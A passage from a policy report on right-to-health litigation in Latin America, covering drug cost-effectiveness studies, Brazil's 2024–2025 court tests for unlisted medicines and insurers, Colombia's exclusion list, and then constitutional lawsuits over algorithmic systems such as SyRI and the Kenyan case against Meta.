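A count of plaintiffs also doesn't show much about where the money goes, because most plaintiffs could be poor while a few expensive cases took most of the budget. Twenty of the suits in Rio Grande do Sul sought treatment costing more than $10,000 a month, and ten of those sought treatment costing more than $30,000. Together, the twenty came to at least $400,000 a month, the same as 2,000 suits of median cost.

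Even if every plaintiff were poor, the people who lost out might be poorer still. Ferraz thought that giving the poorest full access to the courts would magnify the problem "beyond manageable proportions", because judges would be promising unlimited treatment to far more people. The evidence from Rio Grande do Sul is a good answer to Uip, but it does not address this part of the argument.

### What the ordered drugs were worth

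Norheim and Wilson (2014), in *Health Rights Litigation and Access to Medicines*, examined how much the Costa Rican Supreme Court's orders improved health. They found 192 claims for medicines in 2008, about half of them successful. They picked 37 of the successful claims at random and searched for published evidence on each drug.

They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. A drug ranked as high priority if it met four conditions:

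- The illness would otherwise cost the patient more than five QALYs.
- The drug restored more than one QALY.
- Each QALY gained cost less than the country's annual output per person, about $10,800.
- Good trials or pooled analyses of trials supported the result.

A drug had to do well on all four, so a very large benefit could not make up for a very high price.

Of the 37 cases, one ranked as high priority, ten as medium, 18 as low and eight as experimental, so 70% fell into the bottom two groups. Sunitinib, a drug for advanced kidney cancer, gave patients about 0.2 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) at $74,000 per QALY. For comparison, Norheim and Wilson graded the combination therapy for HIV that the same court had ordered in 1997. It gave more than 3.5 QALYs, at a recent price of $1,180 per QALY.

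With 37 cases drawn from fewer than 100, the true share of low-priority and experimental drugs could plausibly lie between about 60% and 80%, which is still a majority. A more serious problem is that "low priority" covers both drugs that help little and drugs that help a lot but are expensive. Norheim and Wilson describe the drugs in the bottom groups as offering marginal benefits at high cost, which is fair for sunitinib. But the low-priority group also includes a dialysis medicine that gave ten QALYs, a benefit a patient would not call marginal, because each QALY cost $100,000. The ranking of such drugs depends on their price, which a government can sometimes negotiate down.

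A sample from 2008 also misses the court's most valuable order. In 1992 the judges refused to make the public health fund pay for an early HIV drug. In 1997 three patients asked for combination therapy, and the court ruled for them. Others then sued and won on the same reasoning, and the fund eventually supplied everyone who had a valid prescription from one of its doctors. Illness among people with HIV fell markedly. Any advantage the first three patients had over others was brief, because the health service soon treated everyone else in their position.

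The two complaints are even easier to separate in a later case. In 2009 a group of older people persuaded the court to order pneumococcal vaccination for everybody over 65, at a cost of $8 million a year. Nobody could accuse them of queue-jumping, since the order covered the whole age group. It was still fair to ask whether the order would displace other spending, but the court at least heard the health minister's experts before it decided.

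Something similar can happen more slowly in Brazil. Plaintiffs in the Rio Grande do Sul sample requested 329 unlisted medicines in 2008, and by 2014 the authorities had added 59 of them to their lists. Biehl and colleagues take this as a sign that the state responds to lawsuits. But the authorities would probably have added some of those drugs anyway, and they can also list a drug for a bad reason, such as the expense of buying it under court order.

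The best recent quantitative work tests whether judges distinguish good-value drugs from poor-value ones. In 2011 Brazil created CONITEC, a commission that weighs a treatment's evidence and cost and advises whether the public health service should cover it. Poirier, Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-specific interrupted time series analyses of judicial deference to health technology assessment*, examined 3,774 court decisions on ten of the country's most litigated treatments. For each treatment, they projected forward the earlier trend in the share of cases patients won, then checked whether the actual share departed from it after CONITEC gave its advice.

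Patients' success rate in court barely changed after CONITEC issued its advice. Patients won 96.4% of the decisions on treatments that CONITEC supported and 96.2% of those on treatments it opposed. One statistical method detected no significant change after the advice, and the other showed an immediate drop of about two percentage points or less. Success rates were too high to rise much after favourable advice, but they could have fallen a long way after unfavourable advice. More than a third of the decisions concerned analogue insulins for diabetes, which CONITEC had advised against covering.

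Poirier and colleagues' data come from three state capitals in the south and southeast and end in April 2015, so they cannot show how judges behaved after the Supreme Federal Tribunal tightened the rules in 2024. For the earlier period, though, the finding strengthens the Costa Rican one, because judges who grant nearly every request are not selecting the cases where an order would do the most good.

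### Who loses, and when nobody does

No study has measured displacement directly. A scoping review, which maps how researchers have studied a subject, found 35 studies of health litigation and equity in work on Latin America up to April 2018. Seventeen concluded that litigation reduced equity, seven that it improved equity, and eleven reached no firm conclusion. Only 20 of the 35 had gathered their own data, and 15 of those covered Brazil alone. None tried to establish whether litigation changed anyone's health. The count of conclusions is therefore weak evidence of how litigation affected equity, especially because many of the studies measured who sued and then inferred who lost out.

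A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the missing measurement. Suppose judges in one province issue 200 orders in a year for a drug that costs $50,000 per patient, for a total of $10 million. If basic care costs $100 per person per year, the same money would have covered 100,000 people for a year. The drug may work well, and the 200 patients may be desperately ill. But if the drug gives each of them one extra year of healthy life, basic care would do as much good by giving each of the 100,000 people about 18 extra hours of healthy life.

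Now suppose the drug was already on the public list and the government had budgeted the $10 million for it. The court orders then add no unplanned cost. The judges make officials deliver a treatment they owed but were failing to provide, and the 100,000 people keep their basic care.

Real litigation falls somewhere in between, as two further variations show.

| Invented case: 200 orders at $50,000 each | Spending the budget did not foresee | People it would have given a year of basic care |
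|---|---|---|
| The drug is not on the public list | $10 million | 100,000 |
| The drug is listed and fully budgeted | Nothing | None |
| The drug is listed and budgeted at a negotiated $35,000, but officials buy it in a hurry at $50,000 | $3 million | 30,000 |
| 148 orders are for listed and budgeted drugs, 52 for unlisted ones | $2.6 million | 26,000 |

The split in the last row is based on real cases. *On the Judicialization of Health and Access to Medicines in Latin America* (Iunes and Guerra Junior, 2023) reports that about 74% of a sample of Colombian health suits from 2021 concerned services or goods that the benefit package already included. Nearly 70% of cases in the Brazilian state of Pará concerned listed medicines, as did about half of those in Minas Gerais in 2010. These are shares of lawsuits, not of spending, and unlisted drugs probably cost more on average.

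A government can also list a drug without budgeting for enough of it. If it promises a medicine to 300 patients and buys enough for 200, a court order for one patient takes a dose from another with the same illness. The order displaces no basic care in that case, but it is pure queue-jumping. The first row of the table also assumes that the $10 million would have gone to basic care. The money might instead have come from another costly hospital drug, or the treasury might have covered the overspend. To know who lost, a researcher would have to trace the money through a health department's accounts, which is much harder than reading court files.

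### Running a health service by court order

Litigation can also disrupt a health service without making it less fair. Frequent court orders make it harder for managers to forecast demand, negotiate with suppliers and treat similar patients alike.

The sums have become large. Iunes and Guerra Junior report that court orders accounted for 4% of the total health budget in the state of São Paulo in 2016, and that their share in Santa Catarina rose from 1% in 2004 to 8% in 2016. In Costa Rica, lawsuits accounted for 2% of the public health fund's medicines budget before 2015 and more than 11% in 2021. Nóbrega, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) report in *Brazilian Supreme Court's Decision On The Provision Of Non-Incorporated Medicines* that the Brazilian health ministry spent $428 million on litigation in 2023, and that lawsuits for drugs rose from 55,600 in 2020 to 76,700 in 2023. These totals overstate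 the unplanned spending wherever patients sued for something the health service already owed them.

The timing of a court order can matter as much as its size. In 2003 the Costa Rican judges deliberated for one hour before ordering the health fund to spend $175,000 a year on a drug for a girl with Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder. Planners could not have included this expense in that year's budget.

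Court orders can also raise the prices health services pay. For *Judicialization of access to medicines in four Latin American countries*, Vargas-Peláez and colleagues (2019) interviewed 50 people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia, including officials, judges, health service managers and patients' representatives. Respondents said that managers usually have 48 hours to comply with an order, which destroys their bargaining position. Normally a health service can buy in bulk, invite competing bids and refuse a bad offer. Under a court order it needs one patient's supply within two days, and the seller may well know this. Iunes and Guerra Junior add that a government may then feel pressure to put the drug on its list just to stop paying the higher price. Neither work measures how much the deadlines add to prices.

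Many cases never reach a final judgment on whether the patient was entitled to the drug. According to Vargas-Peláez and colleagues, judges in Brazil and Argentina often issue a temporary order to supply the drug and leave the case unresolved. Health system managers then have to keep supplying the drug even if it has stopped working.

Judges also contradict one another. In Uruguay, medicine claims go at random to one of seven appeal courts. *Universal access to essential medicines as part of the right to health* describes two similar claims in 2015 for cetuximab, a drug for advanced colon cancer that the health ministry had excluded because it was poor value. On 10 October one court held that poor value was no reason to refuse a patient who could not afford the drug, but on 3 November another held that the ministry could exclude it on economic grounds. The patients' access to treatment depended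 on which court heard the case, and the ministry could not tell whether its own rule was lawful.

The most chaotic episode involved phosphoethanolamine, a compound that no regulator had approved. Some people believed it could kill tumours, but there was no scientific evidence that it worked in humans. A public university in São Paulo had made it for a small number of patients and tried to stop supplying it in September 2015. The following month, the Supreme Federal Tribunal restored one patient's access. Santos (2022) recounts in *Beyond minimalism and usurpation* that by February 2016 courts had issued more than 8,000 orders for individual patients. The university cancelled research and turned its laboratories into a small factory.

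Drug companies had nothing obvious to gain from that episode, but Vargas-Peláez and colleagues' interviewees in all four countries believed that companies encourage lawsuits. They described firms cultivating doctors, patients' organisations and lawyers, and running campaigns to discredit generic drugs. Iunes and Guerra Junior point out that a suit for a medicine starts with a prescription, so a company that persuades enough doctors doesn't need to hire a lawyer. The large number of different lawyers and doctors in Rio Grande do Sul is therefore only weak evidence against company influence. But when judges there specified the form of a drug, they ordered the generic version in about three-quarters of cases, which is not what a brand-name manufacturer would want. Companies probably do encourage lawsuits, mainly for expensive new drugs, but the evidence is largely insiders' accounts.

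The same interviewees also saw benefits in litigation. In each country they approved of lawsuits for medicines that the health service covered but had not supplied, because these forced managers to do their jobs. Respondents in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia also gave litigation some credit for updated medicine lists and new agencies to assess treatments. Biehl and colleagues suggest that governments could use lawsuits as a source of information. If dozens of people from the same district sue for the same listed asthma drug, a health department that reads the claims will learn where its supply chain is failing.

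Even these useful orders have required health services to create separate administrative processes, and according to Vargas-Peláez and colleagues, the added work delays treatment for people who do not sue.

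## How courts and governments tried to restore order

Brazil and Colombia both tried to control health litigation without taking away the right to sue. Brazil mainly changed how judges decide cases, first by giving them medical advisers and later by imposing a strict test for medicines outside the public list. Colombia relied mainly on a 2015 law that changed patients' entitlements by requiring the health system to cover every service the government has not excluded.

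Brazil's Supreme Federal Tribunal (STF) did not agree on a general test for medicine cases until 2024. Brazilian judges were already ordering medicines for individual patients in the 1990s, and the STF endorsed the practice in 2000 in a case about a new HIV drug. *Right-to-Medicines Litigation and Universal Health Coverage* (Socal, Amon and Biehl, 2020) reports that by 2016 the state of Rio Grande do Sul alone had 61,000 medicine cases, which cost 4% of its health budget.

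| Stage | Brazil | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Individual orders | 1990s, endorsed by the STF in 2000 | 1990s |
| Top court responds to overload | Public hearing in 2009 | T-760 in 2008 |
| Expert support for judges | Judicial health forum in 2010, advice units from 2016 | None comparable; judges rely on the treating doctor |
| General rule on coverage | 2024 for the public service, 2025 for private insurers | 2015 statutory law |

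Brazil took 24 years to move from the STF's endorsement to a general test, and 15 of those years came after the public hearing. Colombia's Constitutional Court had general rules for judges by 2008, but it was still supervising the health ministry 17 years later.

### A second medical opinion

A judge who has to decide quickly whether a patient should get a drug may have only a prescription and a report from the patient's own doctor. Brazil's technical advice units, called NatJus, provide a second opinion. The judge sends the unit the medical documents, and its doctors and pharmacists check the published evidence and look for an alternative on the public list. They then send back a non-binding technical note supporting or opposing the request.

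The units grew out of the STF's hearing. According to a guide by the National Council of Justice, CNJ (2026), a working group studied the results, and the council then set up a national health forum to monitor the lawsuits and propose improvements.

Judges follow the advice 76% of the time, according to the best available estimate. It comes from *Impact evaluation of technical notes issued by NATJUS on healthcare judicialization*, which drew on 418 lawsuits filed between 2018 and 2022. Agreement was 82% for notes from the Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo, which runs the national unit, and 68% for notes from other institutions.

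These figures do not show how many judges changed their minds. If judges granted 80% of requests without reading the notes, and the notes supported 70%, their decisions would still match the notes 62% of the time. The hospital also helped carry out the study, so it was partly evaluating its own work.

The same researchers used a statistical model to estimate how judges would have ruled in cases without a note if they had received one. They concluded that the notes saved the public health service R$111.4 million between 2020 and 2022. That is about R$37 million a year, or roughly $7 million, which is small beside the $428 million the federal health ministry alone spent on litigation in 2023. The estimate also depends heavily on which average is used. The researchers multiplied the median saving per case by the number of notes, and using the mean instead would give about R$190 million. They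 did not count the cost of treating patients who became sicker after a judge refused their request.

Judges who handle claims against the public service mostly like the units. In interviews for the CNJ's *Diagnóstico da Judicialização da Saúde Pública e Suplementar* (2025), they called the units' advice essential for telling proven treatments from experimental ones. But some colleagues resisted any limit on their freedom to weigh the evidence, and some appeal courts overturned decisions that relied on the units' notes, arguing that the units were becoming a "third instance", in effect an extra court.

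### The 2024 test for unlisted medicines

In September 2024, in a case known as Theme 6, the STF made expert advice compulsory when a patient asks for a medicine outside the public lists. A "theme" is a legal question that the STF settles with a rule that lower courts must apply to every similar case.

The case began with an order requiring the state of Rio Grande do Norte to supply an expensive drug. According to the STF's *RE 566471* (2024), the judges rejected the state's appeal in 2020 but postponed setting a general rule, and the health service added the drug to its list while the case was pending. In explaining the rule, the STF accepted much of the critics' argument about fairness, reasoning that orders for individual litigants harm the majority who depend on the public service.

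Under the rule, a judge normally cannot order an unlisted medicine, whatever it costs. The exception covers drugs registered with Anvisa, the national medicines regulator, and the patient must prove all six of these conditions:

1. The public health service has refused to supply the medicine.
2. CONITEC, the commission that advises on new treatments, acted unlawfully in not recommending it, or nobody had asked for it to be listed, or the decision is overdue.
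3. No medicine in the public lists or official treatment guidelines can replace it.
4. High-level scientific evidence shows that it is safe and effective. Only randomised trials, systematic reviews and meta-analyses count.
5. The patient clinically needs it, according to a reasoned medical report that also describes earlier treatment.
6. The patient cannot afford it.

The judge must consult NatJus, or other experts if NatJus is unavailable, and cannot rely only on documents from the patient's doctor. The judge may check whether the refusal was lawful but may not redo the technical assessment. A decision that skips these steps is void. If the patient wins, the judge must ask the health authorities to consider listing the drug for everyone.

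The second condition is probably the biggest change, because CONITEC's advice had previously made almost no difference to whether patients won. Now a lawful rejection by CONITEC should defeat the claim even if the patient's doctor strongly disagrees. The fourth condition is hardest for people with rare diseases to meet, because a drug for a few hundred patients may never go through a large randomised trial. Poor claimants will also struggle to assemble this kind of evidence, although the NatJus note can provide some of it.

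### Who pays, and at what price

Theme 1234, which the STF decided alongside Theme 6, deals with a more mundane problem. Brazil's federal government, states and municipalities share responsibility for health care, and they had spent years arguing over which of them should pay for court-ordered drugs. The STF had them negotiate an agreement and then made it binding. TJRJ's *Direito & Saúde*, a compilation by Rio de Janeiro's state court, sets out its terms:

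- **Court.** A claim for an unlisted drug goes to a federal court if a year's treatment costs at least 210 times the monthly minimum wage, about R$319,000 in 2025. Cheaper claims stay in state courts.
- **Payment.** The federal government pays for everything ordered in the federal courts. It reimburses states and municipalities for 65% of the cost of state-court orders worth between seven and 210 minimum wages.
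- **Price.** The judge must cap the price at the discount the company offered CONITEC or the price a public buyer has already paid, whichever is lower. Payment can never exceed the official ceiling for sales to government.
- **Records.** All levels of government must build a national platform that tracks each request from the prescription to any lawsuit.

The price cap directly addresses the weak bargaining position of a health service that must buy by a court deadline. A seller gains much less from a court order if it cannot charge more than it would in a normal public purchase.

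The platform has taken longer. Giusti (2026), in *Nova plataforma do CNJ pretende diminuir a judicialização da saúde*, reports that doctors and health managers in municipalities across five states were due to begin testing it in July 2026, using simulated prescriptions for 30 days. The platform is meant to show a judge whether the patient applied for the drug, why officials refused, which government is responsible, what the drug costs and whether anyone has it in stock. The judge could then often see at once whether a case was about a drug that had not been delivered or a disputed treatment.

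### The 2025 ruling on private insurers

Tens of millions of Brazilians also have private health insurance. The insurance regulator, ANS, keeps a list of treatments that insurers must cover, and for years most judges treated it as a minimum. Brasil de Fato reported that in June 2022 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, ruled that insurers did not have to cover treatments outside the list. Within months, Congress overrode the ruling with a law requiring insurers to cover some unlisted treatments.

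The new law came before the STF that November. Machado Meyer's *Judicialização de tecnologias na saúde suplementar* (2025), a law firm's briefing, dates the final ruling to 18 September 2025. By seven votes to four, the judges kept the law but narrowed it. As Revista Justiça & Cidadania's *A decisão do STF na ADI 7.265* explains, an insurer must cover an unlisted treatment only if all five of these conditions hold:

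1. A qualified doctor or dentist treating the patient has prescribed it.
2. ANS has not rejected it and is not currently considering it.
3. The list contains no adequate alternative.
4. High-level scientific evidence shows that it is safe and effective.
5. Anvisa has registered it, where the type of product requires registration.

The patient must first ask the insurer, and the judge must consult NatJus or another expert before ruling. Unlike Theme 6, the test does not require the patient to be unable to pay. A patient whose treatment is under review at ANS has to wait, but the agency must decide within 180 days, which it can extend by 90. If it misses the deadline, the treatment joins the list automatically. As with the fallbacks in T-760, the regulator's failure to decide has a legal consequence.

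The judges who hear insurance cases often had no access to NatJus, so an obligation to consult experts could achieve little. Those the CNJ interviewed before the ruling called this a "serious problem" and said they relied on the patient's doctor and on earlier decisions by the Superior Court of Justice.

Courts have since begun to turn the test into rules for particular products. In a decision on insulin pumps that TJRJ has circulated, the Superior Court of Justice treated the conditions common to every claimant as already met. Each patient therefore doesn't have to prove the same scientific facts again, and the judgment works rather like an entry on the regulator's list.

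### What changed in the Brazilian courts

The early figures show a modest effect. The CNJ compared state-court decisions on public health care from September 2024 to July 2025 with those from the same months a year earlier. Judges granted about 73% of requests for temporary orders, down five percentage points, and patients won about 84% of final judgments, down four points.

These averages probably understate the change for unlisted drugs, because they include claims for treatments the public health service already had to provide. In the CNJ's sample of public health cases, 51% concerned medicines or treatments the service did not offer. If those cases accounted for the whole fall, their success rate would have dropped by about eight percentage points. Lawyers may also have stopped filing their weakest cases, which would keep the success rate up even if judges had become much stricter.

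Judges consulted the experts more. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported a 40% rise in NatJus technical notes after consultation became compulsory for unlisted medicines. But practice still varies widely between states under the same national rules. According to the CNJ, state judges in Pará granted nearly all requests for temporary orders against the public service in the year to July 2025, while those in Acre granted about 30%.

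New suits against the public health service fell by 6% in 2025, to 353,934, according to Correio da Manhã's *Judicialização da saúde cai, mas estoque segue alto* (2026). Suits against private insurers rose by 6%, so the total fell by less than 1%. By September 2026, new suits against insurers outnumbered those against the public service (Coimbra, 2026, *Planos de saúde superam SUS em número de novas ações na Justiça*).

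The national figures also don't show some movement between courts. TRF3's *Relatório Anual de Atividades (2025)* (2026), from the federal court for São Paulo and Mato Grosso do Sul, shows that health filings in the state of São Paulo fell by 11% across state and federal courts combined. Yet the federal court's monthly intake was consistently higher than in 2024. Theme 1234 sends the most expensive claims to federal courts, so some of that increase may be cases that would otherwise have gone to a state judge.

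The backlog has hardly changed. TRF3 counted 895,368 pending health cases nationwide at the end of 2025, and Giusti reported more than 900,000 in July 2026.

The evidence so far doesn't establish that the 2024 rulings reduced total spending. Justiça em Foco's *AGU evita R$ 1,6 bilhão em despesas e garante critério técnico* (2026) credits the federal government's lawyers with avoiding R$1.6 billion in spending, but that figure depends on what the government would otherwise have paid, and total spending can rise even when some spending is avoided.

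One reason for the small effect is that a stricter test does not help patients whose medicine is listed but missing from the pharmacy. Interfarma, a drug industry association, studied court decisions from January 2022 to April 2025 and found that CONITEC had already endorsed 57.5% of the medicines patients requested (Collucci, 2026, *Mais da metade dos medicamentos pedidos na Justiça*). Interfarma has an interest in blaming the government's supply failures rather than demand for new products, but earlier research in several Brazilian states found similar results.

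Litigation also depends on access to a lawyer. Socal and colleagues found that in 2008 the odds of a municipality in Rio Grande do Sul having at least one medicine lawsuit were about seven times higher if it had a public defender's office, after allowing for differences in income, population and health services. The new tests rightly still let people sue through public defenders, and Rio Grande do Sul still has more new public health cases than any other state.

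Insurers can profit from refusing treatment. The CNJ found that patients won 83% of judgments against Hapvida, the largest insurer, and 88% against Notre Dame, the second largest, yet each settled fewer than 3% of its cases. The council attributes this to many patients giving up after the first refusal. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 treatments costing R$10,000 each, and 20 patients sue and win. The insurer pays R$200,000 plus legal costs and keeps R$800,000. Better medical evidence in court won't change that calculation much, but a fine for each unjustified refusal might.

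### Colombia's list of exclusions

Colombia tried to remove the main legal argument between patients and insurers. Under the old plan, patients had to justify any service that was not on the list. Law 1751 of 2015 instead recognises health as a fundamental right in itself and requires insurers to provide any service the government has not expressly excluded. Gutiérrez Silva calls this a "negative list".

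The government can exclude a service that is mainly cosmetic, lacks scientific evidence of safety and efficacy, lacks evidence of clinical effectiveness, has no approval from the competent authority, is still experimental, or is available only abroad. High cost is not a ground for exclusion. This is a major difference from Brazil, where CONITEC can advise against an effective drug because it is poor value, and a judge must now respect that advice if it is lawful.

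Colombian judges therefore now have a simpler task. If a doctor has prescribed a service and it is not on the list of exclusions, the insurer has to provide it. Yet the number of tutelas rose by half between 2018 and 2025, which suggests that unclear coverage was not the main cause of litigation. The law may have prevented some disputes, and the collapse of large insurers certainly caused others. But T-760 had already established in 2008 that most successful claims were for services the plan included, and broadening the entitlement does not make insurers provide services they already owe.

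The state also has to fund the broader entitlement. It still pays for most services through an annual payment per member, known as the UPC, and this payment has become a central issue in the supervision of T-760. In January 2025 the Constitutional Court's follow-up chamber found the payment insufficient. It ordered the health ministry to readjust the 2024 amount and to review the calculation with insurers, hospitals and patients.

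President Gustavo Petro's government disagreed. It blamed the insurers for mismanaging the money they already received and wanted to end their role as managers of public health funds. Both sides had a point, since an underfunded insurer will delay treatment and extra money paid to a badly run one may never reach patients. The payment calculation also depends heavily on cost data that the insurers themselves report, so the judges were supervising a financial dispute in which the best-informed party stood to gain from a higher figure.

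## How a dispute about AI becomes a constitutional case

To bring a constitutional case over AI, a claimant needs a right that covers the harm, standing (legal permission to sue), a defendant the court can reach, and people to do the work and fund it. Someone who loses a benefit because of a computer model may not know that a model was involved and may have no document to show a judge, whereas a Colombian patient who sues her insurer usually has a prescription and knows that the insurer refused to fill it.

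### What each right requires

One system can infringe several rights at once, and each right calls for different evidence.

| Right | What the claimant must prove about the system | Where the evidence usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | It uses personal data without a legal basis, or more intrusively than its purpose justifies | Statutes, contracts and the operator's own policies |
| Equality | It treats a protected group worse, or makes more mistakes about its members | Error rates for each group, which often only the operator has |
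| Fair administrative action | It shaped a decision about the claimant, who got no proper reasons or chance to respond | The decision letter and the agency's internal procedures |
| Access to information | A public body holds records about it and has no good reason to withhold them | The request and the refusal |
| Health or social security | It reduced or blocked a service that the state owes | Benefit records, household finances and data on other claimants |

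*Simplified. The exact tests vary from country to country.*

Privacy is usually the easiest ground for attacking a whole system, because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the software makes mistakes. *Contesting automation* (Palmiotto and Ozkul, 2024) gives the example of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from many public bodies to detect possible welfare and tax fraud. In February 2020 a Dutch court held that SyRI violated the right to privacy, without requiring the claimants to show that it had accused the wrong people.

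Evidence of mistakes still helps, because judges applying proportionality ask what an intrusion achieves. Germany's asylum authority extracted data from asylum seekers' phones to help work out where they came from. In 2022, according to government figures, 67.6% of the resulting reports contained nothing usable. In 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that officials could not routinely search phones at registration without first considering the other information and documents they had. The court let the authority keep using the technology under strict conditions.

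Privacy claims also fail. In 2026 a UK court ruled that police use of live facial recognition does not violate human rights, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics demand holds firm across core and emerging use cases*. French claimants lost when they challenged Datajust, a project to build a tool for estimating injury compensation. The court reasoned that the decree only authorised a two-year experiment and that judges would not yet use the tool, according to a Council of Europe table of AI cases (2025). Claimants can therefore sue too early, but if they wait until a system is in use, some people will be harmed first.

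Equality claims need evidence that outsiders rarely have. Two refugees in Canada argued that a facial recognition system was inaccurate and prone to misidentify Black women and other women of colour. They won, but the court only sent their case back to the asylum authority for a different panel to decide. It did not stop the authority from using such software on anyone else.

Article 47 of Kenya's constitution guarantees the right to fair administrative action, which entitles people to lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair decisions and often to written reasons. Agencies can avoid the question of whether an AI tool meets this standard by insisting that a human made the decision. For *Climbing a Wall*, Palmiotto and Ozkul interviewed a lawyer at Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, about a tool that recommends whether a migrant should stay on an electronic tag. The Home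 Office, Britain's interior ministry, denied using the tool in the cases that had reached court, but the lawyer said the group knew that officials used it in others.

When officials admit that software contributed to a decision, judges can set demanding conditions on its use. In cases about screening air passengers for terrorism, the European Union's top court required individual review by a person. It also held that self-learning algorithms were incompatible with the right to an effective remedy, because neither the reviewer nor the passenger could be sure enough of how they worked.

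A claim for access to information requires the least proof, since the claimant only has to show what she asked for and why the refusal was wrong. The refusal can become a constitutional case, as it did with CoronApp, Colombia's official Covid-19 app. But requests are slow. The Privacy International lawyer said each of the group's requests to the Home Office had taken about a year or longer to resolve.

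Claims about health or social security depend on showing that the software caused a real loss, and they can also rest on another right. The United States constitution contains no right to health, so people with disabilities in Idaho brought a class action in 2012 arguing that the formula that set their care budgets was arbitrary. They settled four years later. According to MuckRock's *In case after case, courts reshape the rules around AI*, the settlement required the state to make the formula less arbitrary and test it regularly. Rashida Richardson, a lawyer who studied such cases, told MuckRock that some governments had spent millions of dollars on systems and then discovered they did not know how to fix them.

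### Who may sue

Courts traditionally hear cases only from people who have been harmed themselves, a rule that works poorly when software causes the harm. If a camera network scans a million faces, each person loses a little privacy, and few would think it worth a lawsuit. A family that a model wrongly scores as well-off may lose much more and never find out why.

Public interest litigation largely removes this obstacle. Article 22 of Kenya's constitution permits it, along with suits on behalf of a group or of someone who cannot act for themselves. In a suit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, the petitioners argued that they did not need to be Kenyan citizens to sue, according to a ruling published on CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law. They said they represented all Facebook users in Kenya, people whose posts were reviewed by moderators in Kenya, and users elsewhere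 in Africa.

A representative claim against Meta succeeded in Nigeria. Rijo (2026), in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*, reports that a rights organisation, acting for Nigerian users of Facebook and Instagram, sued together with five individuals. On 25 September 2026 a Lagos judge ruled that Meta had violated their constitutional right to privacy by profiling them for advertising without a lawful basis. Meta had argued that its terms of service made the profiling necessary to fulfil a contract, but the judge held that accepting general terms is not consent to profiling.

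Other users benefited less from the orders than from the rules on standing. The judge told Meta to stop unlawfully processing the applicants' data and awarded damages only to the six applicants, who had asked for $200 million and got $100,000. But the judge also gave Meta eight weeks to bring its data processing in Nigeria into line with the data protection statute and file a sworn statement confirming this. That order could benefit every Nigerian user if Meta complies and the ruling survives any appeal.

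Individual claimants are useful even where an organisation can sue alone. ALT Advisory's *Strategic Litigation Toolkit*, a guide for digital rights lawyers, recommends combining individual and organisational claimants, partly because individuals can tell a judge what happened to them while organisations provide expertise and protection. Individuals can also obtain evidence. In its cases over GPS ankle tags, Privacy International worked with migrants who demanded their own data from the Home Office, which an organisation could not have done without a client, and received months of location records. Its staff asked one client about every point on the map and found that the records included places he had never been.

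### A defendant the court can reach

A ministry is the simplest defendant. The constitution clearly binds it, it has an address in the country, and people can request its records. The main complication is that a ministry may refuse to disclose details of software it bought from a company, to protect that company's commercial interests.

A claimant who sues the company directly must persuade the court to apply constitutional rights to a private body. The Lagos judge applied Nigeria's privacy clause in this way, but could also rely on a detailed data protection statute. If the company is based abroad, the claimant must also deliver the court papers there and show that the dispute is sufficiently connected to the country where the case is brought. In Kenya, these preliminary questions have taken up much of the litigation against Meta.

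Abrham Meareg's father, Meareg Amare, taught chemistry at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. During the war in the country's Tigray region, a viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and claimed he had links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the government. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) recounts that users called him a snake, and that some complained people were only warning him with posts instead of taking action. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

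In December 2022 Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International, joined the suit, saying that false posts about him had made it unsafe to return home. The third petitioner was Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates to enforce the constitution. The case's main link to Kenya was a centre in Nairobi where a contractor, Sama, reviewed Facebook posts for Meta.

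The petitioners blame Meta for leaving dangerous posts online and for its recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. They allege that the algorithm amplified hateful content, including material that amounted to propaganda for war (Kenya Law, *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, 2025). Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing such posts because removal could have lowered its user engagement metrics. Meta has said publicly that it invests heavily in moderation and works with partners who have local knowledge.

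The petition cites ten articles of Kenya's constitution, on subjects from life and equality to consumer protection. According to Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, the petitioners want Meta to stop hateful posts from going viral, employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages, and set up a restitution fund for victims. allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* puts the fund at $2.4 billion, though Nothias puts it at 1.6 billion.

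In April 2023 the court let the petitioners serve the papers on Meta in California, because it could not identify a Meta address in Kenya. That September, Meta asked the court to throw out the case. It argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply to harm suffered by foreigners in another country, that it had no staff or infrastructure in Kenya, and that Sama's work there had ended in March 2023. It also argued that the dispute was contractual, and that Facebook's terms of service required users to bring such disputes in the United States. It said the court should follow the doctrine of constitutional avoidance and not decide a constitutional question when contract law could settle the matter.

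Justice Mugambi rejected these arguments on 3 April 2025. As Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) explains, he held that alleged violations of fundamental rights fell within the High Court's powers and went beyond a contractual dispute. He also considered it too drastic to dismiss a case while the parties still disagreed about the facts, especially about Meta's connection to Kenya.

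Gathimba describes the Nairobi centre as the basis for the court's jurisdiction. According to Global Freedom of Expression, however, the judge left the strength of that connection to be decided at trial, so Meta may be able to raise the point again. The ruling also did not decide whether the algorithm had promoted the posts or whether Meta was responsible for the killing.

The judge sent the case to the Chief Justice, who appoints a bench of at least three judges for important constitutional questions. In Katiba Institute's summary, the bench must consider:

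- how far a platform is accountable when its use of AI leads to human rights violations;
- whether its algorithms intentionally discriminate between regions of the world;
- whether a Kenyan court can rule on digital decisions made in Kenya that harm people elsewhere, and on decisions made elsewhere that harm people in Kenya.

The word "intentionally" could matter a great deal, because the petitioners might be able to show that Meta spent less on moderating African languages and that its systems performed worse in those languages, but proving that Meta meant to discriminate would be much harder. The petitioners also have to connect the algorithm to the killing, which probably requires Meta's records of how widely its software spread the posts and to whom.

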